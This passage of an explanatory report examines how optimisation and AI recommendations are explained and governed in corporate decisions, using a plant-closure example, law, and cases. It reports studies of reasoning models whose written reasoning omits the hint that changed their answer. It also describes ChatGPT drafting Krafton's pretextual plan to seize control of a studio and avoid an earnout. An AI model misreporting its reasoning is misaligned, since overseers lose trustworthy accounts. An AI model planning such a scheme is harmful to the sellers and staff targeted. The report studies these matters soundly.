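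A vague question can have the same effect. Suppose a director types "What if we keep Centre open?" If the model adds only the rule that Centre stays open, the solver will close South, and keeping Centre will cost an extra €1.8m a year. If it instead adds a rule that nothing closes, the extra cost is €15.8m. Both versions run without error and produce a fluent paragraph, so the director should see the rule that the model added, in plain words, next to the answer.

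Later systems give the language model less freedom to invent an explanation. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, warn that a model working alone may call an alternative impossible when it is only worse. It might claim that the manufacturer cannot close South because the remaining plants could not meet demand, although North and Centre can make 190,000 units between them. Their method turns the user's question into a constraint and looks for a plan that satisfies it and is at least as good as the original. If no such plan exists, the software extracts a minimal set of conflicting constraints, attaches a prepared sentence to each, and arranges them in a graph that shows how they connect. The language model writes the explanation only after these steps.

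The tests covered project schedules and student degree plans, using data from a real bachelor's degree. Explanations produced with the graph contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors than those produced without it, and in most cases generating an explanation took less time than solving the original problem. The model still writes the final text, so errors remain possible.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

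Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the result. Khan sets a strict standard for optimisers, under which anyone must be able to check every claim in the explanation against the solver's constraints and variables. Software that presents the explanation may reorder or rephrase those claims but not add to them.

Khan compared explanations built this way with those from a separate layer that produced reasons after the solver had finished. In 29% of cases, the separate layer cited a factor that had not decided the outcome. Whenever a rejection had several causes, it left some out, so an operator could fix the reported obstacle and see no change. Khan works for a company in the field, Serana AI, and tested a single satellite schedule, so the 29% figure cannot be generalised to other systems. The test does show that a plausible reason can be wrong even when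 the true one is available in the solver.

Language models can misreport their own reasoning too. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at an answer, picked the cases where the hint had changed the model's choice, and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and answering an exam question is very different from deciding whether to close a plant. Even so, a firm that has a language-model agent formulate its optimisation problem should be wary of accepting the agent's account of why it left out redundancy costs.

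People also invent reasons after the event, and a finance director's account of a closure may be no more faithful than a machine's. But for a board, how a reason was arrived at matters less than whether it is true and sufficient. If closing Centre saves €1.8m a year more than closing South, it does not matter whether a language model worked out that figure before or after writing its explanation. If the recommendation came from a solver, an analyst can check the figure by rerunning the model. This would be harder with a learned policy like Alibaba's, which provides no list of rejected options.

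Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model, which may omit costs the firm faces. If the €2.1m missing from the model turned out to be a cost of running South, the €15.2m figure would still describe the model accurately, but the missing cost would be enough to make keeping Centre the right choice. A clear explanation gives people who know South a chance to notice the omission. Experiments are needed to establish whether reviewers would notice it, because a persuasive explanation could just as easily discourage them from checking.

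### What the law requires

European law contains several rights to an explanation and duties to provide one, but they protect people from certain automated decisions and were not written to help boards choose between plants.

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements in this area apply to high-risk systems. These are built into certain regulated products or used for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to education. Under Article 13, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the firms using them to interpret their output. Under Article 14, they must design the systems so that people can oversee them, including by overriding or stopping them. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for regulated products.

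Article 86 gives individuals the right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a firm's decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the firm bases the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers systems used for any of most of the listed purposes.

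The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved.

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what firms must explain about automated decisions, in a case about the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling the customer the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close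 to a counterfactual explanation. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

Little of this applies to the manufacturer's closure model. The model contains plant costs and capacities but no personal data, the board makes the decision, and choosing between factories is not a listed high-risk purpose. The solver may not count as AI under the Act, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some established optimisation methods from the definition. Most systems that route lorries, order stock or plan production are also largely unaffected.

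The legal position changes when a system starts making decisions about individuals. If the manufacturer used one to choose which of Centre's employees to dismiss, it would be processing personal data for an employment purpose that the AI Act lists as high-risk. A rostering system that assigns work according to each employee's behaviour or personal traits could also be high-risk. Firms therefore need to check a planning tool's classification again whenever they extend its use from decisions about sites to decisions about staff.

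An older law, the EU's 1998 directive on collective redundancies, is more likely to make the manufacturer explain itself. It requires an employer planning more than a certain number of dismissals to consult workers' representatives and give them its reasons in writing, whether or not a computer had any part in the plan. The consultation must cover ways of avoiding the redundancies. Representatives who know that saving just over €1.8m a year would keep Centre open have something specific to negotiate about.

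## The case for disclosing assumptions and alternatives

Directors cannot recompute the recommendation to close Centre, but they can judge its assumptions if somebody writes them down. People who want firms to disclose assumptions rely on what managers already know about the business. A sales director who could never check a solver's search may still know that a competitor is about to leave the market and that demand will probably exceed 180,000 units. A plant manager may know that South has not run at full capacity for years. Directors should also see the next-best plans, because a lead of €1.8m over the runner-up deserves less trust than a lead of €18m.

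The concern here is whether the figures were right, whereas a counterfactual explanation shows Centre's manager which figures would have to change to save the plant.

### The assumption register

An assumption register lists the choices, estimates and omissions that the recommendation depends on. Each entry has an owner, who must defend it and keep it up to date. The entry also records the evidence, the date of the data and any break-even value. The main entries for the closure might look like this:

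| Assumption | Owner and date | Evidence | Closing Centre stops being cheapest if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: lowest annual cost | Chief executive, January | Board strategy | No single value |
| Left out: redundancy pay and other one-off costs | Finance, no estimate yet | None | They are €9m higher for Centre than for South, spread over five years |
| Constraint: North stays open | Chief executive, 2023 | No written reason | The firm drops the rule and demand is below about 176,700 |
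| Demand is 180,000 units | Sales, June | Forecast errors in past years | Demand is above about 186,200 or below about 150,900 |
| Unmet demand costs €400 a unit | Sales, 2022 | One lost contract | The cost is below €300 |
| South can make 80,000 units | Operations, June | It made 40,000 last year | South can make fewer than about 73,500 |
| South's unit cost is €125 at full output | Operations, June | Accounts for 40,000 units | The cost is above €147.50 |
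| Closing Centre removes all €17m of its fixed costs | Finance, June | Nobody has checked the lease | Less than €15.2m disappears |

The rule against closing North is easy to overlook because it never appears as a cost. Without it, the firm could close North and keep the other two plants, which can make 170,000 units between them. At the forecast demand this would cost €54.9m, €0.9m more than closing Centre but €0.9m less than closing South. The rule therefore excluded the second-cheapest plan. If demand fell to 170,000, closing North would be the cheapest plan, at €50.9m against €52.75m for closing Centre. There may be a good reason for the rule, such as a product that only North can make, but the board should know what it is and who decided on the rule.

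### How far each figure can move

The break-even value for demand takes one line to work out. With Centre closed, the other two plants are full at 180,000 units, so each further unit of demand costs the firm €400. With South closed, Centre still has 10,000 units to spare and makes each for €110. Closing Centre therefore loses €290 of its €1.8m advantage with every extra unit, and the advantage is gone after

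€1,800,000 ÷ (€400 − €110) ≈ 6,207 units

That puts the break-even value at about 186,200 units, only 3.4% above the forecast. Demand would have to fall by 16% before closing both plants became cheaper. A director can ask, without any mathematics, how often the sales department's forecasts have been 3.4% too low.

Analysts find each break-even value by changing one figure and holding the rest constant, which can make a recommendation look safer than it is. Suppose demand is 183,000 units and South can make only 76,500. Each figure has moved only about halfway to its break-even value, yet closing South would cost €56.13m, less than the €56.16m for closing Centre. Analysts should also test the most likely combinations of changes, especially in figures that tend to be wrong together.

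The €400 needs similar care. At demand of exactly 180,000, neither closing Centre nor closing South leaves any demand unmet, so raising the €400 to €4,000 would not change the cost of either option. An analyst who used only the central forecast would therefore record no upper break-even value. But if demand is equally likely to be 170,000, 180,000 or 190,000, closing Centre has a higher average cost than closing South once the figure passes €665. The sales department based its €400 on one lost contract, so €665 may be plausible.

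### Scenarios and risk appetite

Across those three levels of demand, closing Centre is cheaper on average but more expensive in the worst case. A third measure is regret, the extra cost of a plan compared with the cheapest plan at that level of demand.

| Measure | Close Centre | Close South | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | €54.9m | €55.8m | Close Centre |
| Highest cost | €58.0m | €56.9m | Close South |
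| Largest regret | €1.1m | €1.95m | Close Centre |

Which row should decide the matter depends on the firm's risk appetite, which the board sets and no calculation can settle. An analyst who reports only the average makes that choice for the board. Closing South works like insurance, because it costs the firm about €0.9m a year more on average but €1.1m less in the worst scenario. This is poor value for a firm with plenty of cash, but it might be worth buying if the firm's bank could call in a loan once annual costs passed €57m.

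The equal probabilities are also an assumption, but a fairly harmless one here. Closing South would have the lower average cost only if the probability of demand being 190,000 rose above about 63%, with the other two scenarios still equally likely.

Robust optimisation builds caution into the search itself. The analyst specifies an uncertainty set U, the range of values the plan must cope with, and the solver looks for the plan x whose worst cost within that range is lowest:

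minimise over x: the maximum, over u in U, of cost(x, u)

The solver closes South if U ranges from 170,000 to 190,000 units, but Centre if U ranges from 175,000 to 185,000. With the narrower range, closing Centre has a worst-case cost of €56.0m, against €56.35m for closing South. The recommendation switches from Centre to South when the top of the range passes 186,200, so whoever sets the range effectively decides which plant closes.

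When many figures are uncertain, the method can become too cautious, because its worst case assumes that they all take bad values at once. Analysts often limit how many can do so together. A board paper on a robust plan should state the range of values the plan covers, what the protection costs if the forecast proves correct (€1.8m a year in this case), and what would happen outside that range.

### What extra capacity is worth

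Analysts also call the dual value of a limit its shadow price. With Centre closed and demand at 180,000, the shadow price of North's capacity is only €25 a unit, which a board would probably ignore. At demand of 190,000 it rises to €300, because one more unit of capacity saves a sale the firm would otherwise lose. The average shadow price over the three scenarios is about €117.

This can suggest a better plan than any on the list. Suppose North could add 10,000 units of capacity for €1m a year, with each unit still costing €100 to make. Closing Centre and expanding North would then cost €54.75m on average and €56.0m at worst, including the €1m. Both figures are lower than those for closing South, and the directors would no longer have to choose between a low average cost and a tolerable worst case.

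Each shadow price needs to be labelled with the set of open plants it applies to. With South closed instead, an extra unit at North would save only €10, the difference between North's and Centre's unit costs.

### Plans that nearly won

Solvers normally return one plan, but an analyst can ask for others that are almost as good. The analyst chooses a tolerance, say 5%, and adds a rule that no plan may cost more than 1.05 × €54.0m = €56.7m. The solver then stops minimising cost and looks for the plan within that budget that differs most from the first. The analyst can repeat the search to find plans that differ from all the earlier ones. For the manufacturer, this produces the plan to close South and, if the firm drops the rule about North, the plan to close North as well.

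Requiring the plans to differ matters more in a large network. A firm with thirty plants might have hundreds of plans within 5% of the best, but many would close the same sites and divide the work only slightly differently, so a board would see them as the same plan.

The tolerance should be at least as wide as the model's known error. The validator found that the manufacturer's model gave a total about 3% below last year's accounts. Closing South costs 3.3% more than closing Centre, so it is far from certain that Centre is the cheaper site to close. The directors can therefore reasonably consider factors the model left out, such as the 10,000 units of spare capacity that closing South would leave at the forecast demand, or whether one site would be easier to sell.

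A director who prefers the runner-up will have to say why, and the reason is often a goal that nobody included in the model. Even so, the solver can only return plans built from options that an analyst has written into the problem. If the analyst left out selling Centre as a going concern, or running it on one shift, no plan will include that option.

### Assumptions that come with a purchased system

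A firm that buys an AI system also takes on choices that its own staff did not make. In a 2026 opinion article for Board Agenda, Nada Kakabadse and Andrew Kakabadse give the example of recruitment software, where one product may prioritise speed, another retention and a third diversity. A board that approves one of these products without asking about its priorities has still chosen them. Kakabadse and Kakabadse add that vendors test products to reduce their own liability, which does not tell a board whether a product suits its firm.

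The buyer of a conventional solver can ask to read its objective. A language model's priorities are harder to inspect because they come partly from alignment training, in which the vendor adjusts the model towards values such as safety and honesty. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tried to measure how far this training limits the advice a firm can get.

The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations a model can realistically produce after alignment. Let p₀ be the probability that it recommends the option it normally favours when the question is neutral. To make it favour the other option, the firm has to push that probability below one half. Park measures the size of the push with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The minimum is

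½ ln(0.5 ÷ p₀) + ½ ln(0.5 ÷ (1 − p₀))

This comes to 0.51 when the model favours an option 90% of the time and 1.61 when it favours it 99% of the time. If alignment allows only a smaller shift, no prompt will reverse the advice. The vendor does not publish the limit, so Park looked for signs of it in the models' behaviour.

The first experiment used 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, contamination at a food plant is within the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either stop production or continue and monitor it. Park put each dilemma to four models 50 times in neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: demands from shareholders, a looming bankruptcy, and competitors who had already taken the commercial option. A reversal means that a model that favoured caution under neutral wording chose the commercial option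 more than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured caution | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

Park reads this as evidence that alignment makes models less able to adapt to a firm's circumstances, but there are other possible explanations. Before alignment, Llama chose the cautious option 49% of the time overall, so this small model may have been close to guessing, and a small shift was enough to count as a reversal. The cautious option was also always labelled B. Finally, a model that still recommends investigating contaminated food when competitors don't may be giving good advice.

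The second experiment is closer to the manufacturer's problem. Park gave the two versions of Llama eight decisions, including whether to relocate a facility to cut costs, and asked them to rank the claims of shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability. Each version answered every question 50 times. Before alignment, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. After alignment, the figures were 28% and 42%. Employees also gained, and the pattern held across the eight decisions. But the rankings were hardly more balanced, as their distance from equal weighting fell only from 0.316 to 0.300.

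This is good evidence that alignment can change whose interests a model favours, because the two versions share the same architecture and received the same questions. But it covers one small model and does not establish whose interests the commercial products favour. The questions were also deliberately vague, and a firm that told the model how much weight to give each group might get a very different ranking.

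Suppose the manufacturer asks a language-model agent to formulate the closure problem and propose a cost for unmet demand. An agent that favours customers might suggest €700 where another would suggest €400, and that difference would be enough to make closing South cheaper on average over the three demand scenarios. Nobody would notice the value judgement because it would look like an ordinary input. The register should therefore record which figures came from the agent, and a manager should take responsibility for each one.

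Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem and advises firms to test models before buying them and after every update. The testing is worthwhile, but three short additions to a prompt are weak evidence that no prompt would work. GPT-5 mini's results suggest that wording can matter a lot. The model always recommended switching to a better supplier when asked neutrally about one whose working conditions were legal but below the company's standards, but never did so after a warning of likely bankruptcy. A manager who tells the agent that the firm is in crisis has added an assumption, so the prompt belongs in the register as well.

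### The West Coast rail franchise

The UK government adopted assumption logs after an expensive failure. In 2012 the Department for Transport held a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. Companies that hold rail franchises have little capital, so the department could ask a bidder's parent company to commit a loan in case the franchise got into difficulty. It had no model for setting the size of the loan. The Laidlaw Inquiry (2012) found that officials instead used one they had built to calibrate a scheme that adjusted franchise payments as the economy grew or shrank. According to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), the department did no extra quality assurance when it changed the model's use.

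Two assumptions caused most of the trouble. The model's results were in 2010 prices, but officials read them as including inflation, which understated the loans by nearly half. The model also assumed that a 1% fall in national income would reduce revenue by about 1.4%, but the department had told bidders it would use 1.8% when adjusting their revenue forecasts. At 1.8%, some of the loans would have been two to three times as large. The department wanted no more than a 4.4% chance that a franchise would default, but tests for the inquiry suggested that, at 1.8%, the loans it requested left that risk at about 30%.

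An internal department paper, probably from January 2012, had identified part of the problem, noting that defaults would increase if revenue responded more strongly to the economy. The inquiry found no evidence that ministers or the department's executive committee knew about the flaws before they chose the winner. The minister's briefing stated that the loan kept the probability of default at 4.4%. That was wrong both because of the flaws and because a committee of senior officials had set the loans using its own judgement instead of the published method, at £190m for First Group and £40m for Virgin.

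The department announced in August that First Group had won, and Virgin went to court. The department discovered the errors while preparing its defence and cancelled the competition in October. The National Audit Office put the cost of staff and advisers at £8.9m by December. In the Public Accounts Committee's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition* (2013), the committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, estimated the cost to taxpayers at £50m "at the very least".

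One line in a register could have shown the minister both revenue figures and what each implied for the risk of default. That line would not have stopped the committee from abandoning the published method, but a record of decisions might have made that harder to conceal.

After the cancellation, the Treasury's most senior official, Sir Nicholas Macpherson, reviewed how departments checked their models. Guidance for analysts followed in 2015, and the current edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). It recommends an assumptions log that describes each assumption, quantifies its effect and reliability, and records who made it, when and why, and who approved it. A separate log does the same for decisions. Analysts may also set a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the model without a review.

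Several of its other provisions address what went wrong in 2012. Old work reused for a new purpose needs more checking. The person who does the analysis must never be the one who formally checks it, however small the job. If there is too little time for proper checks, the analysts should say so openly and state the limitations. For models whose workings nobody can inspect, including many AI systems, the guidance puts more weight on the design of the analysis and on having subject experts check the results.

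A manufacturer could adopt most of this at little expense, and its external auditors already question management's assumptions when they audit accounting estimates. But it should not expect too much, because the Government Analysis Function gives no figures on whether departments that keep logs make fewer mistakes. It also describes an error in school funding allocations for 2024–25 that the Department for Education's quality assurance missed.

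### Keeping the register short enough to use

A real closure model may have hundreds of inputs, and a board that receives all of them the night before a meeting will learn very little. The National Audit Office found that decision-makers at the Department for Transport received papers too late to consider them properly. A long register can even help a manager hide an awkward assumption, because an assumption listed on page 40 has technically been disclosed.

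An analyst can rank the entries and give the board only the top few. For each figure, the analyst divides the distance to the break-even value by the largest error that people who know the figure consider plausible. A result below 1 means a plausible error would reverse the recommendation. Demand is 3.4% from its break-even value, and the scenarios allow for an error of 5.6%. The result is about 0.6, so demand goes on the board's page. South's unit cost is 18% from its break-even value. If the operations team thinks the cost could be at most 10% higher than €125, the result is 1.8 and the entry can go in an appendix.

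Entries without a single break-even value need a different test, because an omitted goal or an unquestioned rule can matter more than any number. The manufacturer's board page might have five lines: demand, South's capacity, the fixed costs that closing Centre would actually eliminate, the missing redundancy costs, and the rule about North.

The ranking depends on honest error ranges. An executive who wants Centre closed could claim that the demand forecast is accurate to within 2%, which would remove demand from the board's page. Someone else should therefore set the ranges, using past errors where the firm has records of them. The full register should also remain available in the appendix, so that a director can check whether it is up to date by picking two entries and asking their owners to defend them.

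## The case for human judgement and personal accountability

Every entry in the manufacturer's assumption register has an owner, but nobody yet owns the decision to close Centre. The sales director can defend the demand forecast and the finance director can defend the fixed costs, but both can truthfully say that they never chose to close a plant. The solver cannot be held accountable either, because it has no duties to shareholders or staff and nobody can sue or dismiss it. Supporters of personal accountability conclude that identifiable people must weigh the recommendation, have the power to reject it and answer for the result.

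They expect this to improve decisions as well as settle who is to blame. A director who will have to defend the closure in public has a reason to ask beforehand how long Centre's lease runs. People can also weigh factors missing from the model. If Centre is the only large employer in its town, somebody has to decide whether €1.8m a year is reason enough to close it instead of South.

### How courts judge directors

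Company law already gives decisions about AI recommendations to people. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the board manages the company or directs those who do. Directors owe the company a duty of care, which includes informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which includes acting in good faith.

The business judgment rule limits how closely a court will examine directors' decisions. If directors acted in good faith, with reasonable care and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, judges will not ask whether the decision was correct. Business decisions are uncertain, and hindsight can make bad luck look like bad judgement. So if the manufacturer closes Centre and demand then rises to 190,000 units, its directors will not be liable merely because closing South would have been cheaper.

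Judges are more willing to examine how the board reached its decision. *Ownership and Trust* (Langenbucher, 2025) explains that shareholders who sue in Delaware must prove that the board failed to collect appropriate information, whereas German directors must prove that they did collect it. *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), a ruling on how Boeing's directors oversaw aircraft safety, states that Delaware directors breach their duty of care only if they are grossly negligent, which in company cases means something close to recklessness. Even then, a company's charter can protect them from paying damages.

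A separate line of cases covers problems that directors failed to act on. Under *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware decision, directors are liable if they did not try to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

A plant closure would rarely lead to a *Caremark* claim. The doctrine would matter more if the manufacturer used AI to monitor safety at South while output there doubled. Fewer alerts could mean the plant had become safer or the software had stopped detecting incidents. Pierluigi Matera, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that directors who never received a warning have not acted in bad faith, but that those who learn the software is missing incidents and do nothing may have.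 In his view, AI changes the evidence directors need to show good faith but not the legal standard.

### Relying on a system's output

Directors cannot check everything themselves, so section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects them when they rely in good faith on information, opinions and reports from the company's officers, employees and board committees. The same protection applies when they rely on "any other person", provided they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care.

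Suppose the solver's report ("optimal, all constraints satisfied, €54.0m") goes straight to the manufacturer's board. Because the solver is not an officer, an employee or a committee, it would have to count as a "person" for section 141(e) to protect directors who relied on its report. That reading seems strained, since the section's conditions concern professional competence. Langenbucher notes that no rule sets separate duties for boards that use a machine, because company law has treated computers as tools, like pocket calculators. Directors who relied on the report alone would therefore probably have to argue that they had informed themselves adequately, without the extra protection of section 141(e).

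Suppose the finance director puts the same figure in a paper under her own name. She is an officer, so her paper is the kind of source the section covers, but the directors must still rely on it in good faith. A director would find that hard to claim if he knew that South had not run at full capacity for years and kept quiet about a plan that depends on it doing so.

If an outside consultant presents the figure, the directors also need reason to believe that the consultant understands plant closures, and the firm needs to have chosen the consultant carefully. Judges review both points strictly. A consultant who can use the software but cannot explain why the model omits redundancy pay would be a poor choice.

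The safest course is therefore for the board to rely on a person who vouches for the output. Vouching must involve more than forwarding the solver's report with a covering note, which gives the board a signature but no further information. The finance director should be able to say where the €17m of fixed costs came from, what the validator tested and which figures she could not confirm. Matera makes a similar point about AI systems that monitor risk: Delaware's courts protect good-faith reliance on competent experts, but section 141(e) may offer little protection to a board that hands everything to a system and never reviews that choice.

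English law supports a similar conclusion. Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires each director to exercise independent judgement. A Mondaq article on AI in English boardrooms explains that directors may give weight to an expert's view, provided they assess it critically, and argues that the same should apply to an AI recommendation.

Section 174 requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. They must meet the standard expected of anyone in their role and also use any extra knowledge they have. A director who once ran a factory should therefore question South's capacity more closely than a former banker would.

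The Mondaq article draws its test for AI from cases about professional advisers. The test has four parts: whether the director had any reason to doubt the output, whether the tool was suited to the decision, whether the director asked all reasonable questions, and whether the director could reasonably have formed a view without help. The manufacturer's model would do badly on suitability if it began as a monthly planning tool and nobody had validated it for closures.

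Germany's Federal Court of Justice set a particularly demanding test in its 2011 *ISION* ruling, holding that directors must use their own knowledge and experience to check whether an expert's opinion is plausible. A company's executive board had raised capital using a strategy that the courts later declared illegal. The strategy came from a member of the supervisory board, who was also a partner in the law firm working on the deal. The executives said they had relied on him and his firm in good faith, but the court rejected this defence.

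A director can apply that test to the closure without understanding the solver. Anyone who has worked in manufacturing would want to know how South could double its output at the same cost per unit.

### The chatbot and the earnout

In a recent Delaware case, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, an executive took advice from an AI system after a colleague had given him an answer he disliked. The judge, Will (2026), set out these facts after a three-day trial.

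Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in October 2021 for $500m plus an earnout, a further payment of up to $250m that depended on the studio's later revenue. Krafton would owe the sellers $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8m, so revenue of about $150m would trigger the full $250m. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of operations, including release dates. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct such as fraud or a felony.

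In May 2025 the studio was preparing to release a sequel to its hit game *Subnautica* that August. Krafton's finance team forecast an earnout of $191.8m, or $242.2m in the best case, for a studio that its own analysis valued at about $93.5m. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover". On 2 June a colleague warned him that even a dismissal for cause would probably not remove the earnout, and could expose Krafton to a lawsuit and damage its reputation. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger) attributes this warning to Krafton's legal team, though the judgment names the colleague separately from the Legal Department.

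Kim turned to ChatGPT, which also gave him an unwelcome answer: the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He carried on and, at ChatGPT's suggestion, formed a task force, Project X, to either negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. When he then asked what to do if the negotiations failed, ChatGPT produced a plan to present the dispute as one about quality and fans' trust, lock down the studio's publishing rights and its access to its own code, prepare material for a legal defence, and offer key staff incentives to stay.

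Krafton did most of this over the next month. It locked the studio out of Steam, the online shop where the studio sells most of its PC games, and posted a message to fans that falsely claimed the founders were considering an invitation to lead the sequel. Its lawyers sent the founders a list of demands. On 27 June, with the negotiations stalled, Krafton's head of strategy told Kim that a takeover might be easier. Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton dismissed Gill and both founders. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early. Gill's replacement worked part-time and had never played any of the studio's games.

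Fortis, which represented the sellers, sued nine days later. Krafton then dropped its stated reason and argued that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three executives had copied company data. Will found that both arguments were pretexts. Krafton had long known about the founders' smaller roles, and the three executives had copied the files to protect the studio's work, kept them confidential and returned them. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the earnout. But he had shared the plan with a colleague, and Will quoted it at length. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* points out that legal privilege did not protect these exchanges because no lawyer took part.

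On 16 March 2026 Will reinstated Gill with full authority over the studio and the release. She barred Krafton from using the studio's board to bypass him, and extended the earnout period by 258 days, the time between his dismissal and her judgment. She did not reinstate the founders, whose roles had become peripheral, and she left any damages to a second phase of the case.

Dhanawade and colleagues note that the judgment sets no new legal standard for the use of AI. Krafton lost because it broke its contract with the sellers, and would presumably have lost even if a management consultant had written the plan. Krafton was also the only defendant, so Will did not need to decide whether Kim was personally liable or whether a director may rely on a chatbot under section 141(e).

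The case is better evidence for accountability than for human judgement. Kim's colleague and ChatGPT's first answer were both right about the earnout. Kim had the information and the power to stop, but he overrode them because he wanted a different answer. He had also chosen the plan's bad objective, and because a person had chosen it, the court could question him under oath, reject his company's excuses and put Gill back in charge.

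### When a decision still belongs to the board

Langenbucher uses two scales, trust and ownership, to assess how much a board can take from a system before the decision stops being its own. Trust is the discretion that courts allow directors, which is wide for business strategy and narrow for compliance with the law. Ownership is how far the directors made the decision themselves instead of taking it from helpers. In this framework, judges should look hardest at decisions that score low on both.

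The manufacturer's decisions might fit her scheme like this:

| | The system's output is one input among several | The board mostly follows the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Business judgement** | Closing Centre after comparing the solver's ranking with South's record and the firm's risk appetite: light review | Closing Centre because the report reads "optimal": closer review |
| **Legal compliance** | Choosing whom to dismiss by criteria that managers set and can explain: closer review | Letting an opaque system choose whom to dismiss: the closest review |

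Langenbucher argues that boards may sometimes use a system whose workings nobody can explain. She gives the example of a drug company whose board invests in research because of protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. The directors need to know how reliable such results are, what it costs to check them, and what the company would lose if they were wrong, but not how AlphaFold predicted the structures. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer's board could use an opaque demand forecaster if it treated the forecast of 180,000 units as uncertain and knew that demand of about 186,200 would reverse the choice.

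She does not extend this tolerance to questions of law. A bank's directors may not weigh the extra profit from installing an opaque lending model against the chance that it discriminates illegally, because they are not free to risk breaking the law.

Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* that courts defer to directors because directors, even when wrong, have made their decisions themselves. If a board follows a system that it cannot meaningfully question, that reason disappears, and a court that still defers may be protecting directors who have given up their role. They therefore consider deference justified only where the system supports human judgement rather than replacing it. As evidence, they would look for records of the board's deliberations, a procedure for dealing with strange outputs, and notes of any disagreement with the system.

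Montagnani and Passador also extend directors' duty of loyalty to cover the system's goals. Directors should disclose any interest in the supplier and find out what the system optimises. British directors must consider the company's wider stakeholders under section 172 of the Companies Act, so relying on a system that counts only shareholders' returns could breach their duties. The manufacturer's model gives no weight to the effect on Centre's employees, so a British board would have to consider that effect separately.

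This argument is weak on how a board can prove it exercised judgement. Montagnani and Passador warn that documentation can become a ritual that replaces judgement, yet most of the evidence they suggest is documentation. A company secretary can record that the board "discussed the model's limitations at length" even if no one was prepared to change their mind. Better evidence would be something the board did as a result of the discussion, such as sending the paper back until finance had read the lease.

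Their argument is about what would justify deference, and they say only that courts may move in this direction. An August 2026 ruling suggests that Delaware's courts are not moving that way quickly.

### How rarely oversight claims succeed

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Boeing's directors had already faced one lawsuit over safety, after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let most of the claims against the directors go ahead, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The shareholders and Boeing then reached a settlement that brought the company $237.5m and required reforms, including a board committee on aerospace safety.

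After the door plug accident, shareholders sued again. They had obtained the board's papers and filled 95 pages of their complaint with warnings from those papers about problems such as defective parts from a supplier, debris left inside aircraft, lost tools and poor records. They argued that the directors had seen dozens of red flags and ignored them.

Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. The board had discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Managers had reported the problems and what they were doing about them. In her view, nothing in the papers showed that the directors knew the company was breaking the law or heading for disaster and chose to do nothing. She reasoned that holding the reports against them would turn good practice into evidence of disloyalty, and she agreed with the defendants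 that treating everything as a red flag would make the term meaningless.

Zurn had to decide whether the directors had acted in bad faith. Directors who try to oversee a company but fail have not acted in bad faith. She did not find that the oversight had worked, and after the accident the US aviation regulator listed 97 alleged instances of noncompliance at Boeing and its supplier. Nelles and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, stress how useful detailed board records can be in defending against such claims. Their firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, represents Boeing and the directors.

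She also distinguished business risks, which directors may judge for themselves, from compliance with the law, where they have no such freedom. Choosing which plant to close is a business risk. If the manufacturer were a Delaware company and its directors approved the closure after a poor but honest discussion, a court would probably not hold them liable.

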